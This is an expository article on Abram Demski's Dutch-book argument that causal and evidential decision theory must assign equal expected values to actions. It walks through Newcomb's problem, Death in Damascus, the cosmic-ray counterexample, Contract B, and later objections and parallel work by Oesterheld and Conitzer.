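# Dutch-booking causal decision theory: Abram Demski's argument that causal and evidential expectations must agree

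## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the first Dutch book (2017–2019)

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its actions will lead to. In most versions, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. This is calculated by taking a number for how good each possible outcome would be (its utility), multiplying it by the outcome's probability if the agent takes the action, and adding up the results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in how they interpret "if the agent takes the action". In EDT, it means given the news that the agent has taken the action. In CDT, it means supposing the agent stepped in and took the action, while everything the action does not cause stayed as it was. For most everyday choices this makes no difference. Philosophers have argued for over fifty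 years about the cases where it does, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT prevails among those who draw the distinction.

Between 2019 and 2021 Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took an unusual approach to this dispute in posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He considered an agent that assigns an action one value when it imagines intervening to take it and another when it conditions on taking it. He argued that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from such an agent. He concluded that the two values should be equal for every action the agent thinks it might take, a thesis he calls CDT=EDT.

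### Two expectations

Write U for utility and Act=a for the agent's taking action a. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and Oᵢ the outcome that a leads to in state Sᵢ. Then the two expectations are

edt(a) = E(U | Act=a) = Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | Act=a)

cdt(a) = E(U | do(Act=a)) = Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | do(Act=a))

Only the probabilities differ. The first kind is ordinary conditional probability, P(S and Act=a) divided by P(Act=a), so edt(a) is undefined when the agent gives the action probability zero. The second kind, written with "do" for an intervention, has no such simple definition. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we believe, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use. If we instead ask what would have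 happened had the weapons programme succeeded, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

CDT and EDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw the agent taking only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Schwarz works through the case for an agent that is 95% confident in the prediction. By the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. In the causal formula, the probability p that the million is there is the same for both options, because the choice cannot alter what is in the box. Taking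 one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000 more for any p, so CDT recommends taking both.

An agent that follows CDT and knows it will take both boxes sets p at 0.05, so its causal and evidential values for taking both are the same, 51,000. For taking one box, its causal value is 50,000 and its evidential value is 950,000. The two values therefore differ only for an action the agent is sure it will not take, and a bet that depends on such an action never pays out. To make the agent lose money, Demski needed a problem where it really might take the action whose two values differ.

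Demski also uses "CDT" more broadly than the philosophers do, for any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals. These include logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if the agent's decision procedure, considered as a piece of mathematics, had a different output. He argues against any difference between an action's counterfactual value and its conditional value.

### Death in Damascus

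The problem he chose goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978). A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen which city to wait in, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. The more the man leans towards Aleppo, the more confident he should be that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. Leaning towards Damascus makes Aleppo look better in the same way, so CDT gives him no stable choice.

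A common solution is to randomise. If Death cannot foresee how a coin will land, tossing one gives the man a half chance of escape, and he has no reason to regret the toss. This doesn't work in Demski's version, because Death foresees the action however the man arrives at it. The man still ends up choosing each city with probability 1/2. Supposing that he intervenes to stay, Death is in Damascus with probability 1/2, so by causal expectation he survives half the time. But his chance of survival is zero conditional on staying and zero conditional on running. Since he will do one or the other, he already believes he will die, yet he values each option as though he had an even chance of surviving.

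### What a Dutch book is

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. The bookie who arranges them knows no more than the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives a simple example. Someone who believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51 will pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. The two bets cost $1.02 and together return exactly $1, so the person loses $0.02 either way.

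Frank Ramsey, in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used this kind of result to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. It is not obvious why a sure loss should count as irrational. The agent might never meet a clever bookie, or might decline to bet, and a bookie who reversed every bet would give it a sure gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, a popular answer is that the loss only illustrates a fault the agent already has, which is that it judges each of several bets to be good when they cannot all be. This is also why the bookie may not have private information, since losing to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that the agent is irrational.

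In some Dutch books, the bookie offers bets at different times, following a plan fixed at the outset. David Lewis devised one against agents who revise their beliefs by any rule other than conditioning on what they learn. Such Dutch books are more contentious. David Christensen, for example, holds that accepting conflicting bets at different times need not reveal any inconsistency, since people may reasonably change their minds. Demski's Dutch book also offers its two bets at different times, though he made the gap between them as short as he could.

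### From causal diagrams to matching pennies

In *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to his series of posts, Demski says he began to doubt in mid-2017 that decision theory needs causality. He examined his reasons for thinking it does and found grounds to reject all of them. His early arguments concerned self-knowledge. In a diagram of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects, the causal calculation cuts the arrows that run into the action, while the evidential calculation keeps them. The two can therefore differ only if something the agent has not observed influences both its action and the outcome. If the agent knows the probabilities with which it will choose each action, and nothing except those probabilities determines which action it takes, there is no such influence and the two expectations are equal.

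Demski recognised this as a version of an old defence of EDT. He also thought its last assumption, that only the odds affect the action, was the hardest to accept. A Death who foresees even a random choice seems to violate it.

By October 2018 he was looking for support in how an agent learns. He proposed that something is wrong with an agent's counterfactual expectations if experience keeps contradicting them in the same direction. His example was a rigged game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before playing. Whichever side the agent shows, it gets 0, and the other side "would have" paid 1. The agent cannot tell beforehand which side that will be, so it chooses more or less at random, and its counterfactual expectation for each side settles at 1/2, though it actually gets 0 every time. If the agent can instead decline to play and receive a sure 1/4, a CDT agent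 compares 1/4 with 1/2 and keeps playing, so it still gets 0. An EDT agent expects 0 from either side and takes the 1/4.

A defender of ordinary CDT can fairly object that the opponent moves second, in response to the agent, so the opponent's move is an effect of the agent's and a competent causal calculation gives 0. Demski got 1/2 because he took the example from a formal setting that allows any counterfactuals. That setting comes from a theorem by Sam Eisenstat, who tended to call such environments unfair and set them aside. Demski preferred to blame the counterfactuals and ask for agents that could not end up with them. Death in Damascus is the better test. It has the same pattern of payoffs, but Death commits to a city before the man acts, so standard CDT does give 1/2.

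Demski saw that a bookie could exploit the mistake by getting the agent to bet on its bad expectations through a side channel, which would be peculiar but not a Dutch book. He suspected that a real Dutch book might come from having the agent bet in the same act as its usual choice, then adding another bet afterward, though he was "not sure of the details".

### The January 2019 construction

Demski had the details three months later. His short note *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) was adapted from an email and grew out of correspondence with Appel, Gerard Roth and Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) made a parallel argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

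The bookie first expands the agent's options in Death in Damascus from two to four: stay, run, stay with a side bet, or run with a side bet. The side bet costs 1 util (a unit of utility) and pays 3 if the agent survives. Because the agent chooses a city and makes the bet in the same act, CDT values the bet by its causal expectation. This is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, so the agent buys the bet.

Immediately after the action, before the agent can observe anything further, the bookie makes a second offer of 0.5 util now in exchange for 3 utils if the agent survives. The intervention is over, so the agent goes back to its ordinary beliefs, which put its chance of survival at zero. It accepts because it expects to gain 0.5 and give up nothing.

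| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet, bought with the action | −1 | −1 + 3 = +2 |
| Second deal, accepted just afterwards | +0.5 | +0.5 − 3 = −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

These stakes produce the same sure loss whenever Death is right more than five times in six, because the agent accepts the second deal as long as its conditional chance of survival is below one in six. An EDT agent facing a perfect Death would refuse the side bet, which it values at −1, accept the second deal, and gain half a util when it dies.

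An agent that foresees the second offer still buys the side bet, because the bookie makes the second offer whether or not the agent bought. At the time of the decision, the agent knows that it will accept the later deal in either case, and its causal expectations value that deal at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. It therefore expects to lose 1 without the side bet and only 0.5 with it, so it buys. It would most prefer to buy now and refuse later, but Demski stipulates that it cannot bind itself. The argument depends equally on the stipulation that everyone gets the second offer. If only buyers got it, an agent that foresaw it would compare −0.5 with 0 and decline the side bet.

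Demski concluded that counterfactual expectations of every kind, physical or logical, should equal evidential ones. He noted that the argument applies only to actions the agent takes with positive probability, and that for a given gap between the two expectations, the amount a bookie can extract shrinks in proportion to that probability. He was also unsure how persuasive a Dutch book should be, since both theories have other dynamic inconsistencies.

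### The cosmic ray

Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, doubted that the trick would work beyond Damascus. In Appel's counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths. Going left is worth 0, going right −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray −1,000. The agent almost never goes right, and when it does, it is usually because a ray has hit it and made it malfunction. So the causal value of going right is about −10, while the conditional value is about −1,010. By Demski's thesis, a bookie should be able to exploit this gap.

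The Damascus recipe fails here because the bet changes the probabilities that the bookie meant to exploit. The bets matter only if the agent goes right, so the bookie offers one that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray hits. Going right with the bet is now worth −10 − 1 + 12 = +1, which beats going left. The agent therefore goes right on purpose, and going right is no longer evidence of a ray. When the bookie then offers half a util for the right to the 12, the agent refuses because it now expects to collect. Philosophers know this difficulty from attempts to measure an agent's beliefs about its own acts by offering it bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the effect to a thermometer that alters the temperature of the liquid.

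Demski replied that he did need the agent to go right sometimes, and he was willing to assume epsilon-exploration, a rule that makes an agent take every available action with at least a small probability epsilon. To keep the bets from changing the agent's choice, he proposed making them tiny. A bet that is attractive at one scale is attractive at any other, and if the stakes stay well below the 10-util difference between the two paths, going left remains the better choice. He admitted that this might not be enough in every problem.

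His numbers put the chance of a ray at one in a million and of exploration at one in a billion, so that, given that the agent has gone right, a ray is the cause about 99.9% of the time. His first attempt cost the agent 0.009 util whenever it went right but nothing when it went left, which is what it nearly always does. He wanted a loss in every case and tried again:

- Before the decision, the agent may pay one millionth of a util for a bet that returns 2 utils if it goes right and a ray hits. That event has a probability of about one in a million, so the bet is worth about two millionths, and the agent buys.
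- During the decision, the agent may receive a tenth of a millionth in exchange for giving up 2 utils if it goes right and a ray hits.

If the agent accepts both deals, the 2-util payments cancel and it loses nine tenths of a millionth of a util whichever way it goes. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent may not accept the second deal. If it goes left, the deal is a gain without risk, because an agent that intervenes to go left cannot also go right. If it goes right, which is the only case where the 2 utils are at stake, CDT advises against the deal. Intervening leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million, so the agent would give up an expected two millionths of a util for a tenth of a millionth. Changing the amounts would not help, because the most the agent will pay for the first bet is less than the least it would accept to undo it when going right.

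A small change to the first attempt makes the idea work. In that attempt, the agent stakes 0.01 on going right to win 0.02 if a ray also hits. Then, while deciding, it accepts 0.001 for going right in exchange for giving up the 0.02. The agent agrees to both deals whichever way it goes. Before the decision, it values the first bet at about ten billionths of a util, so the bookie can charge two billionths for that bet and return one billionth when the agent takes the second deal. The agent now loses a billionth by going left and slightly more than 0.009 by going right, and the bets never make right look better than left. Contract B in Demski's revised 2020 argument also includes a fee that is half refunded. It keeps the order of the cosmic-ray bets, with the evidential valuation first and the causal one second, which is the reverse of the order in Damascus.

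### What stayed open

Appel's objection therefore did not defeat the argument, but it did show that the argument had relied on unstated features of the Damascus example. The two cities in that example are symmetrical, so a side bet on survival favours neither, and both actions have probability 1/2 even without exploration. Demski had said at the start that he would not be rigorous about which decision problems the construction covers. Another commenter pointed out that he had also assumed that the agent reaches a decision. If each leaning towards an action counts as new evidence, an agent in Damascus might reconsider forever, in which case no one could bet with it.

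That same January, Demski asked the forum an open question, *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*. He expected a fairly general theorem and asked what setting would suit it, which assumptions it needs, what general form the book takes, and whether there are interesting cases where it fails. He also asked how it relates to Dutch books in anthropic problems, where an agent is uncertain which of several observers it is. The only proposal he received was a game for many CDT agents, in which each pays a penalty for choosing with the majority and wins a prize for choosing against it. Because the agents all reason alike, each would overestimate its chance of being in the minority, and the house would tend to profit. But a player in the minority would still win, so the game is a favourable gamble for the house and falls short of a Dutch book. Demski gave a better answer himself in 2020.

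## The revised argument of 2020, step by step

Demski posted the new version in June 2020. A software fault seems to have kept it off LessWrong's front page, and it was posted again that October. He said it gave his view as of November or early December 2019, less than a year after the first construction, and that he already had newer ideas by the time it appeared. *Dutch-Booking CDT* now opens with a note that the later version supersedes it.

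The revision supplies the recipe Demski had asked for in *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, one that builds a Dutch book from any decision problem in which the two expectations differ. He presented it as a precise version of an informal argument by Paul Christiano. Christiano reasoned that someone choosing between two options will end up picking one of them, and should then expect whatever outcomes are likely given that pick. They never expect to face the odds that hold under a causal intervention, so those odds have no obvious place in the decision. Christiano took this as a case for EDT. Demski drew the weaker conclusion that the two expectations should agree, partly because he thought the Troll Bridge puzzle favours a CDT agent whose expectations match over an agent that uses EDT directly.

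### Contract B

Take any action a that has positive probability and for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. Immediately before the decision, the bookie offers to sell the agent a contract, B. If the agent then takes a, the seller owes the holder

(cdt(a) − U) · s

where s is +1 if cdt(a) is the larger of the two expectations and −1 if it is the smaller. If the agent takes any other action, B is void. The cdt(a) in the contract is a fixed number, and U is the utility from the original problem with all side bets left out, so the contract does not refer to its own payoff. Whoever holds B is betting against the causal expectation and in favour of the evidential one.

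Before the decision, the agent values B by multiplying the probability of a by the payoff it expects given a:

P(a) · s · (cdt(a) − E(U | Act=a)) = P(a) · s · (cdt(a) − edt(a)) = P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

This value is always positive, since s has the same sign as the difference it multiplies. The bookie sets a price of 2d, choosing any d small enough that 2d is less than the value, and the agent buys.

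The bookie then offers to buy B back for d, and this second offer is part of the decision itself. Each original action now comes in two versions, one in which the agent keeps B and one in which the agent sells it.

- If the agent is considering a, it values the payoff of B under the supposition that it intervenes to take a. That gives s · (cdt(a) − E(U | do(Act=a))), which is s · (cdt(a) − cdt(a)), or zero. Selling brings in d.
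- If the agent is considering some other action, B will be void and is again worth nothing. Selling brings in d.

CDT therefore ranks the selling version of every action above the keeping version by exactly d, so the agent sells the contract. It has paid 2d and received d, so it loses d whichever action it takes and whatever the state of the world.

The cdt(a) term in the payoff fixes the weakness that Alex Appel's cosmic-ray example exposed. Replying to Appel in the comments on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski had wondered about a "bet-balancing scheme" that would not change how the actions compare. Contract B is such a scheme. Holding it adds nothing to the causal value of any action, and selling it adds the same d to all of them, so the agent's ranking of the original actions doesn't change.

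### Why the two steps use different expectations

Some readers could not see why a CDT agent should value B evidentially at one moment and causally at the next. Demski answered that rational agents bet according to their beliefs, and that a bet made during a decision has to use the modified probabilities CDT uses for deciding. He described these as modified beliefs, which led one commenter to object that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for believing. On this objection, a CDT agent never believes the probabilities it computes by intervention, so it seems to have no reason to bet on them.

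The argument doesn't need the agent to believe them, because the agent makes both choices by CDT. In the first step, it evaluates buying B. The purchase influences neither whether the agent will take a nor how U will turn out if it does, so supposing that it intervenes to buy B leaves its ordinary beliefs about both unchanged, including any correlation between them. Under those beliefs, the expected payoff of B is P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|. The conditional expectation thus enters through an orthodox causal calculation. In the second step, the agent evaluates "take a and sell" or "take a and keep". The intervention now includes a itself, which cuts the correlation between a and whatever U depends on. The agent's beliefs can be the same at both steps, but the act it supposes itself to perform is different.

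### Newcomb's problem with numbers

This example uses Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000 and a predictor that is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Utility is measured in dollars. The agent gives itself a 0.1 chance of taking only the opaque box, and "CDT" is used in the narrower sense common among philosophers.

If the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.9, so edt(one-box) is $900,000. The causal value uses the agent's overall probability that the million is there, which is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so cdt(one-box) is $180,000. The causal value is lower, so s is −1 and contract B pays U − 180,000 if the agent takes one box. In that case, the holder of B collects $820,000 if the million is there and owes $180,000 if it isn't. Given one-boxing, the holder expects 0.9 × 820,000 − 0.1 × 180,000 = $720,000. The agent one-boxes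 with probability 0.1, so B is worth $72,000 before the decision, and the agent pays $60,000 for it.

The bookie then offers to buy B back for $30,000. If the agent intervenes to take one box, the chance of the million stays at 0.18, so B is worth 0.18 × 820,000 − 0.82 × 180,000 = 0. The agent now has four options, with these causal values, excluding the $60,000 already spent:

| Option | Boxes | Contract B | Sale | Total |
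|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, keep B | $180,000 | $0 | – | $180,000 |
| One box, sell B | $180,000 | – | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Both boxes, keep B | $181,000 | $0 (void) | – | $181,000 |
| Both boxes, sell B | $181,000 | – | $30,000 | $211,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes and selling, and it would recommend selling even if the agent were going to take one box. Either way, the agent ends up $30,000 poorer than if it had never met the bookie.

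The buy-back price need not be half the purchase price. Any positive sum is more than the agent thinks B is worth at that point, so a greedier bookie could charge just under $72,000, pay back a dollar, and keep almost everything. The value of B before the decision is therefore the ceiling on the loss, and it falls as one-boxing becomes less likely:

| P(one-box) | cdt(one-box) | Gap from edt(one-box) | Value of B |
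|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1 | $180,000 | $720,000 | $72,000 |
| 0.01 | $108,000 | $792,000 | $7,920 |
| 0.001 | $100,800 | $799,200 | about $799 |

The gap widens as the agent grows surer of taking both boxes, but it can never exceed $800,000, and the probability it is multiplied by goes to zero, so the product does too. By the usual standard of Dutch books this makes no difference, because any sure loss counts as a failure. Demski thought it might matter on a more forgiving standard. In logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, the reasoner is expected to lose some money to clever bookies and fails only if its losses are unlimited. On a standard like that, an agent might be allowed larger gaps between cdt(a) and edt(a) for its less likely actions, and be allowed to keep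 them longer.

The recipe also handles the cosmic-ray case. With Demski's probabilities, B written on going right is worth about 0.001 utils, because there is about a one-in-a-million chance that a ray hits and sends the agent right, where it loses 1,000 utils. The bookie can sell B for 0.0008 utils and buy it back for 0.0004. This requires the agent to sell on both paths, even when a ray has made it malfunction, a requirement that critics later emphasized.

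The 2020 wording does not resolve the case of an agent that foresees the buy-back. If the agent knows that it will sell B for $30,000 whatever happens, it should expect to lose $30,000 by buying B, and so decline. Making the second offer to everyone, as Demski did in 2019, solves this problem. At the moment of choice, the bookie pays $30,000 to anyone willing to take the seller's side of B, whether or not they hold the contract. CDT values that obligation at zero during the decision, so the agent will accept in either case. It foresees that without B it will be taking $30,000 for an obligation that its present beliefs price at $72,000, an expected loss of $42,000. With B, the two contracts cancel and it loses only $30,000, so it buys B. In general, this works when 2d is less than P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, the same condition as before.

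### Three assumptions

The recipe requires a to have positive probability, both because edt(a) would otherwise be undefined and because the agent would pay nothing for a contract it was sure would be void. Demski considered several reasons why an agent should give every action some chance, including epsilon-exploration, which he liked less than he used to. He regarded all of them as speculation about how widely the argument applies. He and his critics came to disagree mainly about where such probabilities could come from.

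He also assumes that splitting each action into "sell" and "keep" leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The two versions of one-boxing must together have the probability of 0.1 that one-boxing had before, though either version may have probability zero. We have good reason to expect this of an agent that chooses by CDT, because the offer adds the same amount to every action. In the table above, taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 with or without the sale. An agent that chooses in some other way might still change its action probabilities. Demski ultimately treated the assumption as part of the set-up, much like the imagined genie in other arguments about irrational preferences, who can swap any good for any other. He doubted that an appealing theory of counterfactuals would escape the argument by denying this premise.

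The last assumption is that accepting a bet changes nothing else. Appel's agent did a just to collect, and contract B gives its holder no reason to do that, but the agent must also expect the bet to change nothing else when it buys. An agent with stranger counterfactuals might think that signing the contract would bring on some disaster, and refuse. Demski granted that he was assuming "reasonable counterfactual evaluations", and pointed out that Dutch book arguments normally take this for granted. They assume, for example, that betting against a proposition doesn't make it more likely to be true.

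A commenter objected that the price of B should depend on the probability of a given that the agent intervenes to buy. If buying changes that probability, they said, the argument might only limit how far the two expectations can differ, without forcing them to be equal. Demski replied that the stakes could be tiny, which he thought would be enough unless two actions are exactly tied. They are tied in Death in Damascus, but there the sale adds d to both cities. He also argued that anyone who accepts Dutch books in general but rejects this one must name the principle that rules such situations out, and he could see none.

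The commenter replied that a bet on one's own action is more circular than an ordinary bet, and that a proper argument should model the circularity. Demski saw nothing unusual in this, since a voter can bet on an election. He also described an imp, an image he had met among philosophers, that sits on the agent's shoulder, watches without interfering, and forms probabilities about what the agent will do. The usual Dutch books apply to the imp, and Demski asked why the agent should be exempt. The commenter noted that the imp never has to act, so it never reaches the step at which it would sell the contract back. Demski conceded this and said he offered the imp only as an aid to intuition. He also admitted that his case was not fully convincing, because actions we can influence might obey different laws of probability, though he did not know what those laws would be.

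The construction greatly reduces the worry for an agent whose choices follow CDT, because the agent can work out that holding B will not change its ranking of the actions. It therefore has little reason to think that buying B will change what it does.

### Does the bookie know too much?

Contract B depends on the agent being unsure what it will do, so a critic may suspect that the bookie profits by predicting the agent's choice. Such a prediction would be private information, so the bets would not count as a Dutch book.

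Demski answers the charge of inside information by arguing that the bookie's plan is the same whatever the agent chooses. If the agent takes a, the contract has no causal value, and if it takes something else, the contract is void, so the bookie can buy it back cheaply in both cases. To write and price the contract, the bookie needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a). The agent knows these numbers too, since they are its own, so this reply seems decisive.

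### May the agent change its mind?

Another critic held that the agent is right to buy B and right to sell it later. While the agent is considering an action, it knows that it will take that action, which it did not know when it bought B. People often have good reason to reverse a purchase when they learn something new.

Demski denied that the agent learns anything. It makes no observation between the two offers, and when it considers taking a box, it is only asking what would happen if it did. He then argued that learning something would not help. Someone who buys a ticket for an outdoor concert, refundable at half price, may sensibly return it on hearing that it will rain. But if they would return it whatever the forecast said, they should never have bought it. The CDT agent is like the buyer who would return the ticket regardless, because it prefers to sell B alongside every action open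 to it. Even if considering an action did count as learning that it will take that action, the agent would sell B whatever it learned.

Conditional expectations produce no such pattern. An agent that used them at the second step would sell B if it were taking both boxes, because B would then be void, and keep B if it were taking one, because B would then be worth $720,000. Weighted by the probabilities of the two actions, these values average 0.1 × 720,000 + 0.9 × 0 = $72,000, which is what the agent thought B was worth at the start. The causal values are zero for both actions, so their average is also zero. A defender of CDT can reply that the agent was supposed to use intervention only to choose, not to predict its winnings, and that the two tasks may call for different numbers. But the agent still pays $60,000 for a contract it is certain to sell for $30,000, and the defender has to explain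 why that is acceptable when the agent has received no new information.

### Actions with probability zero

The argument so far does not work against an agent that is certain to take both boxes. Demski tried to extend it to such agents by supplying a value for edt(a) where the ordinary definition gives none. Jessica Taylor had already defined a version of EDT that does this. Contract B is still worth nothing to the agent beforehand, so he reversed the transaction. The bookie pays the agent a small sum to accept a bet that is conditional on a. The agent accepts because it expects the bet to be void, and the bookie later charges it a larger sum to cancel.

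In the Newcomb example, an agent certain to take both boxes puts the chance of the million at 0.1, so cdt(one-box) is $100,000. Suppose the supplied value of edt(one-box) is $900,000. The bookie pays the agent $1 to accept a bet that yields U − 500,000 if the agent takes one box, and at the moment of choice offers to cancel it for $10. The agent takes both boxes, ignores the offer and keeps the dollar, so there is no Dutch book. But if we compare only taking one box with the bet kept and taking one box with the bet cancelled, CDT prefers to cancel, because it values the bet at −$400,000. It therefore ranks an option with a certain $9 loss on the bets above an otherwise identical option without a certain loss. Demski called this "moderately damning".

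It may be less damning than that. An agent whose cdt(a) and edt(a) for one-boxing were both $100,000 would still take the dollar for a bet it expected to be void, and would still rather pay $10 than take one box with the bet in force. The sure loss of $9 therefore does not depend on any disagreement between cdt(a) and edt(a). The disagreement affects only how the agent judges the cancellation. By the supplied conditional value, the bet is worth $400,000 to an agent that takes one box, yet under CDT that agent should pay to cancel it.

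## Objections to the argument, and the parallel debate in philosophy

Contract B earns the bookie money only if the agent is unsure what it will do, and a defender of CDT can answer that a rational agent should not be unsure. The agent knows its beliefs and its decision rule, so it can work out which action it values most and conclude that it will take that one. It then gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. The defender can accept that cdt(a) and edt(a) are equal for the action the agent takes, because supposing something the agent already believes should not change its other beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, the two theories disagree only about the value of the action the agent does not take.

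Demski agreed that the argument does not apply to an agent that already knows what it will choose, but he thought such agents are rare. Game theorists assume that choices are known when they reason backward from the last move of a game, but a realistic agent usually can't predict the result of its own calculation before finishing it.

Demski also pointed out that the usual causal treatment of Death in Damascus leaves the man undecided between the two cities. A defender who insists that agents always know what they will do has to give up that treatment, and Demski did not know how a traditional causal decision theorist would maintain that claim.

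His remaining reply was that philosophers think of CDT as a standard for judging choices, not as a program that an agent runs. It should therefore give good advice to any agent, including one that is unsure of its next move or does not normally follow CDT. Defenders of CDT rely on this view themselves. One of their favourite examples against EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. EDT seems to advise against smoking, although smoking does no harm in the story. It is hard to see how an agent that followed either theory could end up in that situation, but defenders answer that a decision theory must advise other agents too. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this way of testing theories, so the reply is less persuasive to some of Demski's colleagues than to philosophers.

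### Where the uncertainty comes from

Alex Mennen, commenting on the 2020 post, asked where the positive probabilities were supposed to come from and predicted that no answer would save the argument. Epsilon-exploration was the obvious candidate. An exploring agent picks one action as its intention, and that action gets all the probability that exploration does not use up. In the Newcomb example, suppose the agent always intends to take both boxes and takes one box only when exploration makes it, which happens 10% of the time. It buys B for $60,000 as before. Nine times in ten it carries out its intention, which is to take both boxes and sell B for $30,000. One time in ten, exploration makes it take one box. The agent never intended to take one box and sell, so it still holds B, which is now worth $720,000 on average. Its expected result from the bets is

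0.1 × 720,000 − 60,000 + 0.9 × 30,000 = 72,000 − 60,000 + 27,000 = +$39,000

The agent usually loses $30,000, but a loss is not certain, and on average the bookie loses money. The agent sells B only when B is worthless.

Mennen also considered an agent that can decide in advance what to do with B if exploration overrides its intention. This agent would keep B, because its decision about B leaves the link between exploration and the prediction intact. Even by causal reasoning, B is worth $720,000 in that case, more than the $30,000 the bookie is offering.

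The example requires a predictor that can foresee exploratory choices. If exploration depended on a die that nobody could predict, taking one box would give no evidence about its contents, and the two expectations would agree. Demski told another commenter that, more generally, an EDT agent can see a prediction as correlated with its action only if the predictor knows something about the action that the agent doesn't. When the predictor knows no more than the agent, EDT takes both boxes too.

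The agent may instead be unsure because it is waiting for information. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the transparent box holds a bill for $1,000 instead of cash. The agent will look before choosing, and the predictor is still right 90% of the time. A CDT agent takes one box if it sees the bill and both if it sees cash, so B is again worth $72,000 before the agent looks. On seeing the bill, the agent knows it will take one box. It raises its probability for the million from 0.18 to 0.9, values B at $720,000, and keeps it. Mennen added that rewriting the contract to use the agent's later expectation would not help. By then the agent will know its action, and the two expectations agree for a known action, so the agent would pay nothing for the contract.

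### What CDT recommends to an exploring agent

Demski answered that the exploring agent may escape the Dutch book, but CDT still recommends one, because it advises selling B however many boxes the agent takes.

This answer works only if the exploring agent can choose to "take one box and sell" at the moment exploration makes it take one box. Mennen's agent can choose only an intention and perhaps a fallback, and CDT applied to those choices recommends a plan that makes money. Another commenter reached the same conclusion by imagining a harmful button that an agent would press only during a seizure. The agent buys insurance against pressing it, then decides to leave the button alone and sell the insurance, but sometimes a seizure strikes before it can do either. The commenter suggested treating the decision as the action and the seizure as part of the environment, which would probably remove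 the problem without abandoning CDT. The same reply applies to the cosmic-ray version of contract B, since a malfunctioning agent may be unable to sell.

Demski's conditions exclude cases where the agent is still waiting for information, because the bookie makes the first offer immediately before the decision. The remaining case is an agent that is unsure because it has not finished calculating, the kind Demski had in mind when he appealed to logical induction. If this agent compares its current estimates and acts on the result at once, it has the same beliefs at both offers and suffers the sure loss. If it first notices which action the comparison favours and revises its estimates, it has learned something between the offers, and Mennen's objection applies again. The argument is therefore strongest against agents that act without this revision.

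The worry that buying B might change the agent's later choice largely became part of this dispute. The commenter who raised it concluded that keeping the stakes small would often resolve it, and that it mattered mainly because it could strengthen Mennen's objections.

An agent that revises before acting may never finish revising, as a comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT* pointed out. A reply to *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* adds that an agent trying to simulate itself would not finish either, so a real agent would have to use a rough estimate of its own behaviour. Once it acts on that estimate without further revision, the bookie can bet with it again.

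### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid most of these difficulties with a problem in which CDT recommends a bad purchase whatever the agent believes about its own choice. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1 or buy nothing. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box the buyer takes therefore contains the money with probability 0.25, and the buyer loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average.

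Under CDT he should buy a box anyway, whereas an EDT agent buys nothing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take neither box, the first or the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50.

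So far the buyer loses money only on average. Letting him return the box for a small fee would not make the loss certain, because a buyer who expected to return the box would not buy it. Demski's buy-back has the same problem when the agent foresees it. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He has now lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have declined both offers and lost nothing. An outside predictor can fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed, so that she has no private information.

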